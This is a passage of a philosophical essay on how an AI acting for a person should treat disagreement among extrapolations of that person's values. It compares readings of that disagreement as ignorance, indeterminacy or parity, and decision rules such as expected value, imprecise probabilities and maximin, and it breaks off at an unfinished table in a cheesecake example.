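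Logic alone does not separate the two theories. Both accept that patch 6 is red or not red, and that some patch is the last red one. Some supervaluationists give up familiar forms of argument, such as proving a claim by deriving a contradiction from its denial, when the argument contains the word "determinately". But Williams prefers a version that keeps classical logic and the principle that every claim is true or false. He sees supervaluationism as a family of theories, and thinks we should distinguish its members by their consequences for belief, desire and action.

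For example, suppose someone divides the range from red to orange into a thousand patches, and consider the claim that patch 545 is the last red one. An epistemicist thinks this very unlikely but allows that it might be true. On Williams's approach, nearly every sharpening puts the boundary somewhere else, which makes the claim false. Someone who judges by one of those sharpenings will deny even that the claim might be true.

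The two theories also fit different attitudes towards H. If H's real view is a hidden fact, it makes sense to wonder what it is, to hope that it is total utilitarianism and to look for more evidence. As Williams observes in *Indeterminate Oughts*, all of this seems out of place for someone who knows that there is no such fact.

### How confident should one be?

Even if an AI knows that it is indeterminate whether H's values favour total utilitarianism, it needs some attitude to the claim that they do. Philosophers usually describe such attitudes with credences, which are degrees of confidence from 0 to 1.

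One option is to match credence to degree of truth, so that the AI has a credence of 0.45 that H's values favour total utilitarianism. This is simple, but an AI that was merely unsure of H's true view could have the same credence and calculate the same expected values. It also requires an exact figure, 0.45, which depends on what we count.

Williams instead represents the attitude by a set of credences, one for each sharpening. An AI that knows all the facts about H should have credence 1 that H's values favour total utilitarianism on the sharpenings where they do, and credence 0 on the rest. The set therefore contains only 1 and 0. Some philosophers who use sets of credences for ordinary uncertainty also include all the values in between, but Williams considers that arbitrary here because no sharpening supports a credence of, say, 0.45.

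A set of credences can represent ignorance and indeterminacy together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone mislabelled H's file and that all hundred runs ended in total utilitarianism. On a sharpening that favours total utilitarianism whether or not the file is right, the AI should have a credence of 1 that H's values favour total utilitarianism. On any other sharpening, its credence should be 0.5, because the claim is true only if the file is wrong. Better record-keeping could remove the doubt about the file, but if the labels proved correct, the set would still contain more than one number.

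An AI can know that a claim is indeterminate and still have a single credence in it. Williams invents the word "hails" and leaves it indeterminate whether it means heads or tails. Before someone flips a fair coin, you should be 50% confident that it will land hails, because that is the right credence on either meaning. Similarly, if two extrapolations of a person's values favored different but equally likely outcomes, an AI could have a single credence that the outcome the person values will happen.

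A third answer is to reject both the claim and its negation. Williams attributes this view to Field, who thinks that anyone who believes a claim is indeterminate must reject both. The AI would have a credence near 0 that H's values favour total utilitarianism and a credence near 0 that they do not, while remaining certain that they either do or do not. This fits the idea that neither claim is true, but it breaks the ordinary rule that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. It also makes expected value hard to calculate, because the AI would weight each of the three theories by its credence in that theory, and it has almost no credence in any of them.

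Stephen Schiffer proposes a separate kind of partial belief for vague matters. If two unrelated claims each have an ordinary credence of 0.5, the credence that both are true should be 0.25. But if Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, Schiffer thinks we should be just as confident that he is old and bald as that he is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a difficulty in combining the two kinds of belief. If we add that Donald has an even number of hairs, which is precise but unknown, our confidence should fall, so Schiffer needs further rules for mixed claims. An AI would often need them too, since most choices it makes for H will involve both unknown facts and borderline values.

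Williams's sets seem the most useful of these for an AI acting on someone's values. They let the AI represent ignorance and indeterminacy separately and still use ordinary expected value within each sharpening. But the AI also needs a separate decision rule for cases where different acts are best under different sharpenings.

### Words, people or values?

A claim may be indeterminate because of its words or because of what it describes. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, calls the first source semantic and the second ontic, and adds epistemic sources, such as our limited ability to tell similar things apart. He also points out that a word like "good" can be vague in several ways at once, because it leaves open which qualities matter and how to weigh them. "H's values" similarly leaves open which of H's reactions count and how much weight each should get.

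Most philosophers treat the vagueness of "bald" as semantic. If "H's values" were vague only in that way, a builder could remove the vagueness by defining the phrase. But the definition would guide the AI well only if something about H justified it.

Schoenfield raises a related problem for moral words. A couple are agonizing over whether an abortion would be permissible when an anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". From the data, they work out that the word applies to their case. It would be strange if this settled their moral question, although similar data could reasonably settle whether someone counts as bald.

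This example is part of an argument that if robust moral realism is true, so that moral properties belong to the basic structure of the world, then any moral vagueness is ontic. The vagueness would remain even for all-knowing speakers of a language that described the world perfectly.

If small changes in usage shift the meaning of "permissible", an anthropologist could answer moral questions by studying how people use the word. Williamson's explanation of our ignorance has the same problem, because it also depends on shifting meanings. If the meaning stays fixed when usage changes, more careful usage could not make the word precise, and Schoenfield argues that the vagueness must be ontic, meaning that it lies in morality itself. Anyone who finds ontic vagueness unacceptable can use the same argument to reject either robust realism or moral vagueness.

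Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, replies that a word's meaning can be both stable and vague. On the theory he defends, "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to move from "that was wrong" to blaming the person who did it. The word's reference stays the same when people change which acts they call wrong, so the anthropologist's data would not help. But several slightly different properties may justify blame equally well, leaving it indeterminate which one the word refers to. The vagueness is then semantic even for a realist. A drawback is that the theory requires many precise moral properties with slightly different boundaries. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends the remaining option, an epistemicist account of moral vagueness, against recent objections.

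This dispute bears directly on H only if moral realism is true and H's values are supposed to track the moral facts. A realist could then think that population ethics has no determinate answer, so H's runs might reach different answers even if nothing was wrong with H's reasoning. For a subjectivist, the source of the indeterminacy is more likely to be in H. Giovanni's dispositions settle his case, because he would give up the same belief however someone presented the conflict to him, but H's dispositions leave the choice between the three theories open.

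A subjectivist can still agree that the indeterminacy is semantic in one respect. A complete description of H's brain might contain nothing vague, and the vagueness would appear only when we asked which of H's dispositions count as H's values. A builder can remove this vagueness by redefining "values", and H can remove it by coming to hold a stable view, but only the second gives the AI a better reason to think that it is acting on what H wants.

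### Can a disjunction be true if neither half is?

In the table, "H's values favour one of these three views" is determinately true, although none of the three claims it combines is. Critics object that a disjunction is true only if at least one of its parts is true. Field illustrates the worry, which he calls Williamson's puzzle, with Joe, a borderline case of a rich man. Joe is either rich or not rich. If he is rich, it is a determinate fact that he is, and likewise if he is not. So there is a determinate fact about whether Joe is rich. The same argument would show that H's values determinately favour a particular one of the three views.

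Some supervaluationists define truth as truth on every sharpening. A disjunction can then be true even though none of its parts is. This gives up the principle that every claim is true or false. It also conflicts with the natural idea that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. If that pattern holds for every sentence, "patch 6 is red or not red" implies that either "patch 6 is red" or "patch 6 is not red" is true.

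Others accept that one of the three claims about H is true, but say that it is indeterminate which. They reject the step in the argument about Joe from "he is rich" to "it is a determinate fact that he is rich". On Field's account of reference, words like "refers" can be indeterminate together with the words they describe, which suggests how this view can work. If "true" is indeterminate in the same way, it applies to the first claim about H on a sharpening that favours total utilitarianism, and to the second on one that favours average utilitarianism. On every sharpening, it applies to exactly one of the three claims.

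This answer keeps more of our ordinary reasoning, but it sounds very close to the uncertainty reading. Both sides say that one of the three claims is true and that nobody can say which. They disagree about whether it makes sense to look for the true one, and about what an AI should believe and do in the meantime. Someone who sees no difference on these points has little reason to distinguish the two readings.

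### Is the set of sharpenings itself vague?

The definitions so far rely on a sharp line between admissible and inadmissible extrapolations, but some procedures will be hard to classify. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. For example, twilight is the borderline between day and night, and it is also unclear when twilight begins.

Suppose all 15 runs that ended in average utilitarianism opened with a slightly leading story, so it is unclear whether they were fair. If we include them, it is indeterminate whether H's values favour average utilitarianism. If we leave them out, none of the remaining 85 runs favours it, so H's values determinately do not favour it. It is therefore indeterminate whether the claim about average utilitarianism is indeterminate. Leaving them out also raises the degree of truth of "H's values favour total utilitarianism" from 0.45 to 45/85, or about 0.53.

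A supervaluationist can apply the same method again by considering every acceptable way of drawing the set. But "acceptable" is vague too, and adding any finite number of levels only postpones the problem. Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, deny that there are further levels. Others reply that "borderline" has borderline cases of its own, like any other vague word. Kit Fine, who had advocated supervaluationism, later proposed a different approach that treats vagueness as a feature of a whole range of cases and not merely of a single case.

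Higher-order vagueness limits how precisely anyone can apply the theory, though the theory can still be useful. A builder has to give the AI a definite set of extrapolations, and the exact boundary of that set will be partly arbitrary. As a precaution, the builder can check which conclusions change when the doubtful runs are added or removed. Here, H prefers people flourishing to the same people suffering whether or not those runs are included, but whether average utilitarianism is still a candidate depends on 15 doubtful runs.

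## Is there a third reading, on which the options are on a par?

On both readings so far, spread leaves us without a ranking we can rely on, because either we don't know the true one or several have an equal claim. Some philosophers think there is sometimes a definite truth about how two options compare, even though neither is better and they aren't equal. They describe such options as "on a par".

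Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, imagines someone comparing a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher. Say that the law career pays $150,000 and that, after careful thought, she judges neither career better than the other. Perhaps they are equally good. But anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other, so a law career that paid $151,000 and was otherwise the same would have to beat philosophy. She doesn't think it does. If L is the law career, L+ the same career with the extra $1,000, and P the philosophy career, the argument runs:

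1. L is not better than P, and P is not better than L.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than P.
4. So L and P are not equally good.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. A small improvement breaks a real tie. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, considers a donor who can pay a charity by Visa or Mastercard and has no reason to favour either. If Visa adds 0.5% to the donation, the donor should obviously use Visa. The same 0.5% would not help someone choose between repaying a debt and sending the money to a village in urgent need.

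### Four explanations of the pattern

One explanation is that she doesn't know how much each career is worth. Suppose philosophy is worth 100 to her, law is worth either 80 or 120, and the extra $1,000 is worth 1. The improved law career is then worth 81 or 121, so she still can't tell which career is better. On this view, one of them was better all along, and she was wrong to conclude that neither was.

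Chang replies that some comparisons leave little room for ignorance. You taste a coffee and a jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what you could be missing about your own taste. Chang admits that most important choices are not like this, since nobody has the same authority over which career would be better for them as they have over which drink tastes better to them. For those cases, she argues that even people who have studied the options thoroughly often judge that neither is better and that a small improvement to one wouldn't change this, and she asks why so many careful people would make the same mistake.

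Vagueness also produces the pattern. Williams supposes that a gift to an arts charity does 20 units of good for the arts, while a gift to a homeless charity does 25 units by relieving suffering. It is indeterminate how much weight the arts should get, but every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, with the rest going to the relief of suffering. At 0.4, the arts charity scores 8 and the homeless charity 15. At 0.6, the arts charity scores 12 and the homeless charity 10. Adding 1 to the arts charity's score makes the results 9 to 15 and 13 to 10, so it remains indeterminate which gift is better.

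The third explanation is about the person's attitudes. Her preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, she prefers neither and is not indifferent between them. In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2008) treats preferences as dispositions to make reasoned choices. Someone who is indifferent is equally ready to take either option and chooses without difficulty, whereas someone with a gap in her preferences sees reasons on both sides and has not balanced them. She may still pick one if she has to, but the conflict remains. No single utility function can represent such a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The corresponding claim about value is that the careers are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation holds between them. Joseph Raz took the small-improvement pattern as the mark of incomparability.

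Chang's own explanation is parity. Two options are on a par if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, she describes her case for parity as an argument by elimination. It therefore depends on ruling out the other explanations, and vagueness has proved the hardest to rule out.

### Broome's argument that vagueness leaves no room for parity

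In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), John Broome argued that if "better than" is vague, there is no room for parity or incomparability. He holds one option fixed and varies the other. Piggins and Salles (2007) illustrate the method with two job candidates, varying the quality of one candidate's teaching while his research stays the same. With the two careers, we can keep the philosophy career as it is and vary the lawyer's salary.

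Suppose that law is definitely worse than philosophy at $50,000 and definitely better at $500,000. Suppose also, as a defender of parity might say, that between $140,000 and $160,000 law is definitely neither better nor worse than philosophy, nor equally good. Since "better than" is vague, law should not become definitely better at an exact salary. There should be a borderline range, say from $160,000 to $200,000, where it is unclear whether law is better but clear that it is not worse.

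Broome's next premise is the collapsing principle, which Gustafsson (2018) states in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* for any comparative, such as "redder than" or "better than". By this principle, if "y is better than x" is false but "x is better than y" is not false, then x is better than y.

At $180,000, it is false that philosophy is better than law, and not false that law is better than philosophy. The principle then implies that law is better, which contradicts our assumption that this is a borderline case. The same reasoning applies to every salary in the borderline range. A zone of parity would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, which seems unlikely for a word like "better". Broome concludes that there is no such zone and that the careers in the middle are all borderline cases.

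The principle is attractive because, at $180,000, law has some claim to be better than philosophy, while philosophy has none. One might think this advantage is enough to make law better.

Luke Elson gives a counterexample to the collapsing principle in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*. He likes to take his holidays in large countries but doesn't otherwise care about size, so any two large countries are equally good for this purpose, as are any two that are not large. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. It is false that Ireland is better than France, and not false that France is better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is therefore better than Ireland, which is possible only if France is large. By the same reasoning, China is better than France, which is possible only if France is not large.

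Broome accepts this counterexample in his chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz, but he calls it highly contrived and thinks the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. Gustafsson denies that the principle rules out borderline cases, but finds it implausible anyway. Erik Carlson had already called the principle dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). A weaker version, on which x must be better than y or equally good, avoids Elson's counterexample and would still exclude parity, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe this version.

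Broome's later chapter relies more on gradation. Raising the lawyer's salary from $145,000 to $155,000 should bring law closer to being better than philosophy. If the middle range is vague, it does, because law is then better on more of the sharpenings. If law is on a par with philosophy at both salaries, the raise seems to make no difference to how they compare. Broome considers this evidence inconclusive, but adds that vagueness better explains what goes wrong when someone makes a series of hard choices and ends up worse off. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* also defends the vagueness view, without using the collapsing principle. These arguments make vagueness a serious explanation of hard choices, but they don't show that parity is impossible.

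### Do hard choices leave something to resolve?

Chang has two main arguments on the other side. The first is meant to show that options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad sculptor, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so they are comparable. If a small change in one respect cannot make comparable artists incomparable, then Mozart is also comparable to each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo.

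The worry is that similar steps could show that a single grain of sand is a heap. Chang replies that "comparable" may not be vague, since comparability doesn't seem to come in degrees, though she isn't sure that this settles the matter. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the reply fails.

Her second argument concerns how people may settle a case. Suppose Jack has to sort things into two piles, bald and not bald. Herbert is a borderline case, and Jack knows everything about his hair, so Jack may as well flip a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack have no real disagreement. But if Jack has to say whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, Chang thinks a coin flip would settle nothing. If Jill gave the opposite answer, they would have something to argue about. Chang calls the question that remains after the coin flip a resolutional remainder, and concludes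 that hard comparisons are not borderline cases.

Williams replies that Herbert is a misleading example because nothing important depends on where Jack puts him. He describes a case with much more at stake. Alpha is about to enter a machine that will change her body and mind so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is still her. Alpha will receive some goods now in exchange for forced labour later, and she must choose whether Omega or an unrelated person, Beta, will do the work. Omega would have to work twice as hard as Beta and for twice as long. If Omega is Alpha, Alpha ought to choose Omega, because Omega will then have benefited from the goods. Otherwise, she ought to choose Beta, whose burden is lighter.

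No values conflict here, since everything depends on whether Alpha is Omega. But the case has the features that Chang finds in hard choices. Cutting Beta's work from a day to 23 hours doesn't settle what Alpha should do. Neither option is definitely wrong, so a neutral observer could not condemn her for taking either. And it would be callous to flip a coin and then think no more about it.

Williams also explains why the question stays open. When Alpha chooses Omega, she commits herself, without grounds, to the judgement that she is Omega. Someone else in her position could just as easily choose Beta, and Alpha would have to say that this person had judged falsely and acted wrongly. But both reached their judgements in the same way, so Alpha must admit that her method is unreliable. She will therefore be tempted to reopen the question, and when the stakes are high she will feel what Williams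 calls angst.

In her chapter of the collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Chang answers that the remainder is not a feeling and doesn't depend on the stakes. A teacher might judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the answer, but picking one arbitrarily would not make it the more beautiful. Chang can explain why if the paintings are on a par, because it is then simply false that either is more beautiful.

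But that explanation leaves parity with a similar problem. Once the teacher knows that the paintings are on a par, she has nothing left to find out about which is more beautiful. Chang accepts that the comparison is then fairly easy. She thinks the remaining difficulty in a choice between careers is whether to commit to one of them, which can create a new reason to pursue it. So the sense that something remains to be resolved does not clearly favour parity over vagueness, since a defender of either view can explain it.

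### Permissible preferences

Rabinowicz shows how parity could work without relying on this disputed feeling. He starts from an old idea in the philosophy of value, that one thing is better than another if people ought to prefer it. Following Joshua Gert, he separates what rationality requires from what it permits:

| Relation between x and y | What rationality requires or permits |
|---|---|
| x is better than y | One must prefer x |
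| x and y are equally good | One must be indifferent |
| x and y are on a par | One may prefer x, and one may prefer y |
| x and y are incomparable | One may not prefer either or be indifferent |

Incomparability is a demanding condition in this scheme, and Rabinowicz is unsure how often options of the same general kind meet it. A possible example is a mother who must choose which of her children to save, but he wonders whether rationality or morality forbids her to have a preference. He also recognizes a weaker form, in which a gap in one's preferences is permissible but not required.

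Parity therefore does not imply that anyone's preferences are incomplete. One person may prefer law and another philosophy, each with a complete ranking, without either making a mistake. The first person also doesn't have to believe that law is better. Rabinowicz needs to distinguish preferring an option from judging it better, because he uses preference to explain what "better" means.

Gert represented each option by a range of permissible strengths of preference. On his rule, one option is better than another only if the weakest permissible preference for it is stronger than the strongest permissible preference for the other. This rule can miss small improvements. If the range for the law career is 10 to 40, and an extra $1,000 moves it to 11 to 41, the ranges overlap, so the better-paid career does not count as better.

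Rabinowicz instead uses a set of permissible preference orderings, some of which may contain gaps. Suppose there are two, both without gaps, with the best option first:

- L+, L, P
- P, L+, L

Both rankings put the improved law career above the original, so it is better. They differ on whether philosophy ranks above either version of law, so philosophy is on a par with both versions. This is the small-improvement pattern, and nothing in it is unknown or vague. Rabinowicz later acknowledged several objections to the model, and in *Value Relations Revisited* (2012) he reinterpreted the notion of preference to meet them.

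### One set of utility functions, three meanings

The same mathematics can represent all three readings, because the numbers in the earlier decision table don't show why it has two columns. In that table, option A is worth 100 on extrapolation 1 and 0 on extrapolation 2, and B is worth 0 and 100. A new option A+, worth 101 and 1, would beat A on both extrapolations but still lose to B on the second, by 1 to 100.

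| Reading | What the two columns are | "One of A and B is better than the other" | Is picking A over B a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Candidates for the person's true values | True | Yes, if extrapolation 2 is the true one |
| Indeterminacy | Sharpenings of the person's values | Determinately true, but indeterminate which | Indeterminate |
| Permission | Rankings the person may rationally hold | False | No |

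On all three readings, picking A when A+ is available is a mistake. The two columns could also describe a person with incomplete preferences, who prefers one option to another only if both columns favour it. She prefers A+ to A and has no preference between A and B. She might have no preference because she is ignorant of something or because the options really are on a par, and whether she could still go wrong by picking A over B depends on which it is.

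If H's hundred runs are sharpenings that disagree about the larger and the happier population, it is indeterminate which one H's values favour. On the third reading, the runs are permissible places for H's reflection to end, so H's values favour neither population and allow both. The 45 runs that ended in total utilitarianism then carry no more weight than the 15 that ended in average utilitarianism, because a ranking does not become more permissible when more runs reach it. On the indeterminacy reading, the share of runs can serve as a degree of truth.

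The third reading is closer to the indeterminacy reading than to the uncertainty reading, because it also implies that nothing makes one of H's extrapolations the true one. An AI therefore has no hidden answer to look for. Parity and indeterminacy can also occur together. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) adds vagueness to his model of permissible preferences. For example, if it is unclear whether the 15 runs with the leading story were fair, it may be unclear whether the preferences they support are permissible for H.

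An AI's designers would also need to specify whether a ranking must be permissible for people in general or for H. Rabinowicz's orderings are those that a rational person could have, and both total and average utilitarianism may pass that test. But if H was already firmly committed to average utilitarianism, an AI acting for H could not ignore that commitment just because other rational people reject the theory. The set for H must contain only the rankings that H could reach without abandoning what H already cares about. Chang's idea of commitment raises a further difficulty. If H committed to one of two options that are on a par, H could gain a new reason to pursue it, but an AI that picked the same option for H would not have made that commitment on H's behalf.

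## How should one choose if the spread is ignorance?

On the uncertainty reading, every option has a definite value for the person, the one the true extrapolation assigns to it. An AI that doesn't know which extrapolation is true can estimate this value by averaging over the candidates, weighting each by its probability of being true. In the earlier decision table, A is worth 100 on extrapolation 1 and 0 on extrapolation 2, and B is the reverse. The compromise M is worth 70 on both, and the default S is worth 50 on both. If extrapolation 1 has a probability of 0.6, A has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. B has 40, M has 70 and S has 50, so the AI should choose M.

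Neither extrapolation gives A a value of 60. But suppose an AI serves a thousand people with tables like this one, and extrapolation 1 is true for 600 of them. If it picks A for everyone, they get an average of 60 by their own true values, and if it picks M they get 70. On the indeterminacy reading, these people have no true values to average, so the figure of 60 would need some other justification.

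If p is the probability of extrapolation 1, then A has an expected value of 100p and B has 100(1 − p). A beats M when p is above 0.7, and B beats M when p is below 0.3. Between these thresholds M is best, so new evidence about the person changes the choice only if it moves p past one of them. At a threshold, a tiny change in the evidence can move the AI from M, which both extrapolations rate fairly well, to A or B, which may be worthless.

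### Choosing an option that is certainly not the best

M is not the best option on either extrapolation, so an AI that picks it knows that another option would be better by the person's true values. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend choices of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). In one of their examples, Susan can give a drug to a human, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them. She is evenly divided between two views about how much chimpanzees matter. Giving the whole drug to either patient is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while splitting it is slightly wrong on both. They think she should split it, since otherwise she risks doing something terrible.

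Another of their examples concerns a single person's good. Rebecca is evenly divided over whether a good life is one of pleasure or self-realization. She can choose a life of luxury, a life of secluded study, or a middle path on which she misses only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. The middle path is clearly sensible, but few real compromises give up so little. In the table, if the two extrapolations are equally probable, a compromise has to be worth more than 50 on both to beat A and B.

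They also argue that we should handle ignorance about values by the same rule as any other ignorance. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of pi should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7, even though the answer is already fixed. An AI that lacks the computing power to finish an extrapolation is in the same position. In another example, Sophie is unsure whether chickens are persons, and can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat one. Similarly, an AI may not know whether its doubt about H concerns H's brain or the right standard for idealizing. If both questions have true answers, it can treat both kinds of doubt the same way.

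A simpler rule is to act on the most probable extrapolation. If the shares of H's hundred runs were probabilities, the most probable would be total utilitarianism, with 45 runs. But suppose those runs are split between two versions of the theory that differ slightly about animals, 25 for one and 20 for the other. The compromise, with 40, is now the most probable view, although nothing relevant to the choice between populations has changed. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a rule of this kind for moral theories, count two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that most views would then split into many improbable versions. The rule could select a theory with a probability of 2% over 98 versions of a rival with 1% each, even if all 98 agreed about what to do.

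Choosing the option most likely to be best, whichever extrapolations support it, avoids this but still ignores how much is at stake. In the table, this rule would pick A over M if A had a 0.51 probability of being best, giving up a certain 70 for a roughly even chance of 100 or nothing.

### Small probabilities and very large stakes

Because expected value takes account of stakes, an unlikely extrapolation can decide the choice. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives an example with a moderate moral theory and a fanatical one with a probability of 0.00001. The first option is worth 10 on the moderate theory and 5 on the fanatical one. The second is worth 5 on the moderate theory and 1,000,000 on the fanatical one. Their expected values are about 10 and 15, so maximizing expected value favors the second option even though it is almost certainly worse.

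H's case could easily have the same result. Suppose the choice is between a billion people with a wellbeing of 9 each and a trillion people with a wellbeing of 6 each. Total utilitarianism favours the trillion by 5,991 billion units. Average utilitarianism favours the billion by 3 units, or by 3 billion if we match the two scales at a population of one billion. If these are the only two candidates for H's true view, a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is total utilitarianism is enough to make the AI choose the trillion.

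Infinite stakes cause worse problems for maximizing expected value. If one extrapolation treats lying as infinitely bad, even a 1% chance that it is true outweighs the ten lives that a lie would save. If another extrapolation treats failing to save those lives as infinitely bad, both options have an expected value of minus infinity, and the rule can't choose between them. If a single option has some chance of being infinitely good and some chance of being infinitely bad, its expected value is undefined.

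MacAskill and colleagues reply that ignorance about facts raises the same problem, since there is some chance that an infinitely good heaven exists and admits only churchgoers. They expect that whatever solves the problem for facts will also solve it for values. They add that some absolutist theories may only rank options, so that lying is worse than letting people die but not by any particular amount.

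Baker doubts that the usual solutions carry over. One is to convert the values to a scale with an upper limit, so that enormous stakes count for little more than large ones. A limit of 100 favors the moderate theory in his example. But suppose one theory has a probability of 0.49 and 100,000 at stake, while another has a probability of 0.51 and 10,000 at stake. Both amounts convert to almost exactly 100, so the method favors the second theory, although the first has ten times as much at stake. A person can also be unsure whether such a limit is appropriate, and it is unclear how to account for that doubt.

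Another solution is to rescale the theories so that equally probable ones have equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues suggest doing this for theories that share no common scale, by giving each the same variance, a measure of how much the values it assigns to the options differ. Baker objects that this discards real differences in stakes. He imagines someone evenly divided between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a philosophy of taking it easy modelled on a character from the film *The Big Lebowski*. If the two views had equal influence, drinking and bowling would count for as much as saving lives in that person's decisions.

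The uncertainty reading makes this objection stronger. Equal influence might be a fair way to settle a dispute between people, but an AI estimating one person's true values has no reason to be fair to the candidate extrapolations. If the extrapolation with the larger stakes is the true one, the person has that much to gain or lose.

Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, thinks that the dominance of high stakes and the difficulty of comparing theories come from how we assign values to options. He proposes valuing an option by how much the decision-maker desires it on the supposition that a given theory is true. This could suit extrapolations of one person, because that person's desires might supply a common scale. On the supposition that total utilitarianism is true, H might want the trillion people to exist, but not two thousand times as strongly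 as H would want the billion on the other supposition. However, H has never thought about population ethics and may have no stable desires of this kind. The proposal would also let the unreflective H's desires determine how much the more reflective versions count.

A common scale is even harder to find if an extrapolation leaves some options unranked. MacAskill and colleagues first consider a cautious rule, on which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value however we fill in the missing comparisons. They then imagine someone who is 99.99% confident in utilitarianism and gives the remaining probability to a theory on which different people's wellbeing can't be compared. We could fill in that theory's missing comparison with a huge number favoring curing one person's headache over saving a hundred other people's lives, so saving the lives doesn't count as better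 under the cautious rule. They avoid this result by giving the theories equal variance, which brings back Baker's objection.

### When there are no usable probabilities

The hundred runs show how often H would reach each answer under one way of varying the introduction. They don't give the probability that each theory is H's true view, because the most common answer might be common due to a tempting mistake. To treat 45 runs as a probability of 0.45, the AI would need some reason to think that a run is equally likely to be right whichever theory it ends in.

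Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, argues that precise probabilities can mislead people whose evidence is this poor by encouraging them to look for the best option when the evidence cannot identify one. Rationality may only rule out some options. He represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares to a committee whose members each have their own precise opinion. An AI might have grounds for giving extrapolation 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, but not for anything more exact. The expected value of A would then be anywhere from 40 to 80, while M's would stay at 70.

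*Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999) distinguishes two reasons a person might have a set of probabilities rather than a single one. If the probabilities are imprecise, the person is committed to one of them but can't identify it, whereas if they are indeterminate, the person regards several as permissible and sees no reason to pick one. So indeterminacy can return even on the uncertainty reading, because there may be a fact about which extrapolation is true but no fact about how confident the AI should be in each.

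Levi permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one probability in the set. In his example, one can take either of two gambles or refuse both. The first wins $55 if one hypothesis is true and loses $45 if another is true, and the second does the reverse. The set contains every probability from 0 to 1. Whatever the probability, at least one gamble has an expected value of $5 or more, so refusing is never best and Levi rules it out. He then changes the gambles so that they win $45 and lose $55. At a probability of 0.5, both now lose $5 on average, so refusing is permissible.

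If we add $45 to every payoff in the first version and $55 to every payoff in the second, the gambles become A and B from the decision table, and refusing becomes a certain 45 in the first and a certain 55 in the second. Levi's test therefore permits a compromise between A and B only if it is worth at least 50. M passes, but S fails because M is always better.

The statistician Peter Walley uses a more permissive rule, maximality, which rules out an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the set. It permits refusing in both versions. Levi objects that maximality ignores a difference between the versions, since in the first no permissible opinion supports refusing. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes 2007) compares these and several other rules, and uses a numerical example to show that they can recommend different choices.

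Levi's test can leave several options permissible. According to *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, he then breaks ties by considering security, meaning how bad the results could be. If every probability from 0 to 1 is permissible, the test leaves A, B and M. A and B could each be worth 0, but M is worth at least 70, so the second step selects M. The same article argues that this two-step rule, though very plausible, departs further from expected utility theory than leaving some options unranked does.

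Maximin picks the option whose worst result is the least bad. It selects M here, but it would also select a compromise worth only 45, or even 1, because A and B could each be worth 0. This holds even if extrapolation 1 is 99% likely to be true. A milder version compares each option's lowest expected value across the set of probabilities. If the probability of extrapolation 1 ranges from 0.75 to 0.9, A has an expected value of at least 75 and beats M.

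Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes a system for AI that reverses Levi's order. It simulates many possible futures and sets of values, rejects any policy that is too likely to end very badly, and then picks the remaining policy with the highest expected utility. If extrapolation 1 has a probability of 0.8, A's expected value of 80 is higher than M's 70. But if the system allows at most a 10% chance of a result below 20, it rejects A and picks M.

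Levi's first step has the same form as Caprice, a rule for indeterminate values that permits whatever is best on at least one sharpening. The two can give different results, because Levi's set may include a probability of 0.5, on which M is best, but M is not best on either of the two sharpenings. Even an AI that believes in one true extrapolation may have to use a rule much like those for indeterminacy. Conversely, Armstrong's weighted sum of H's three theories works like expected value, although he thinks there is nothing left to know. To get from a reading to a decision rule, a designer also has to decide what the weights mean and how much caution to build in.

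### The cheesecake example

Yudkowsky proposes a different kind of caution, in which spread and distance weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". For example, he imagines an 80% probability that our very distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He doubts that this would justify encouraging people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but thinks it probably would justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

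Expected value alone doesn't support this asymmetry. Suppose a cheesecake is worth 100 if the future selves come to value it and 0 otherwise, and making or saving one subtracts 20. The table shows gains and losses relative to the present situation.

| Option | If they value cheesecake | If they don't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
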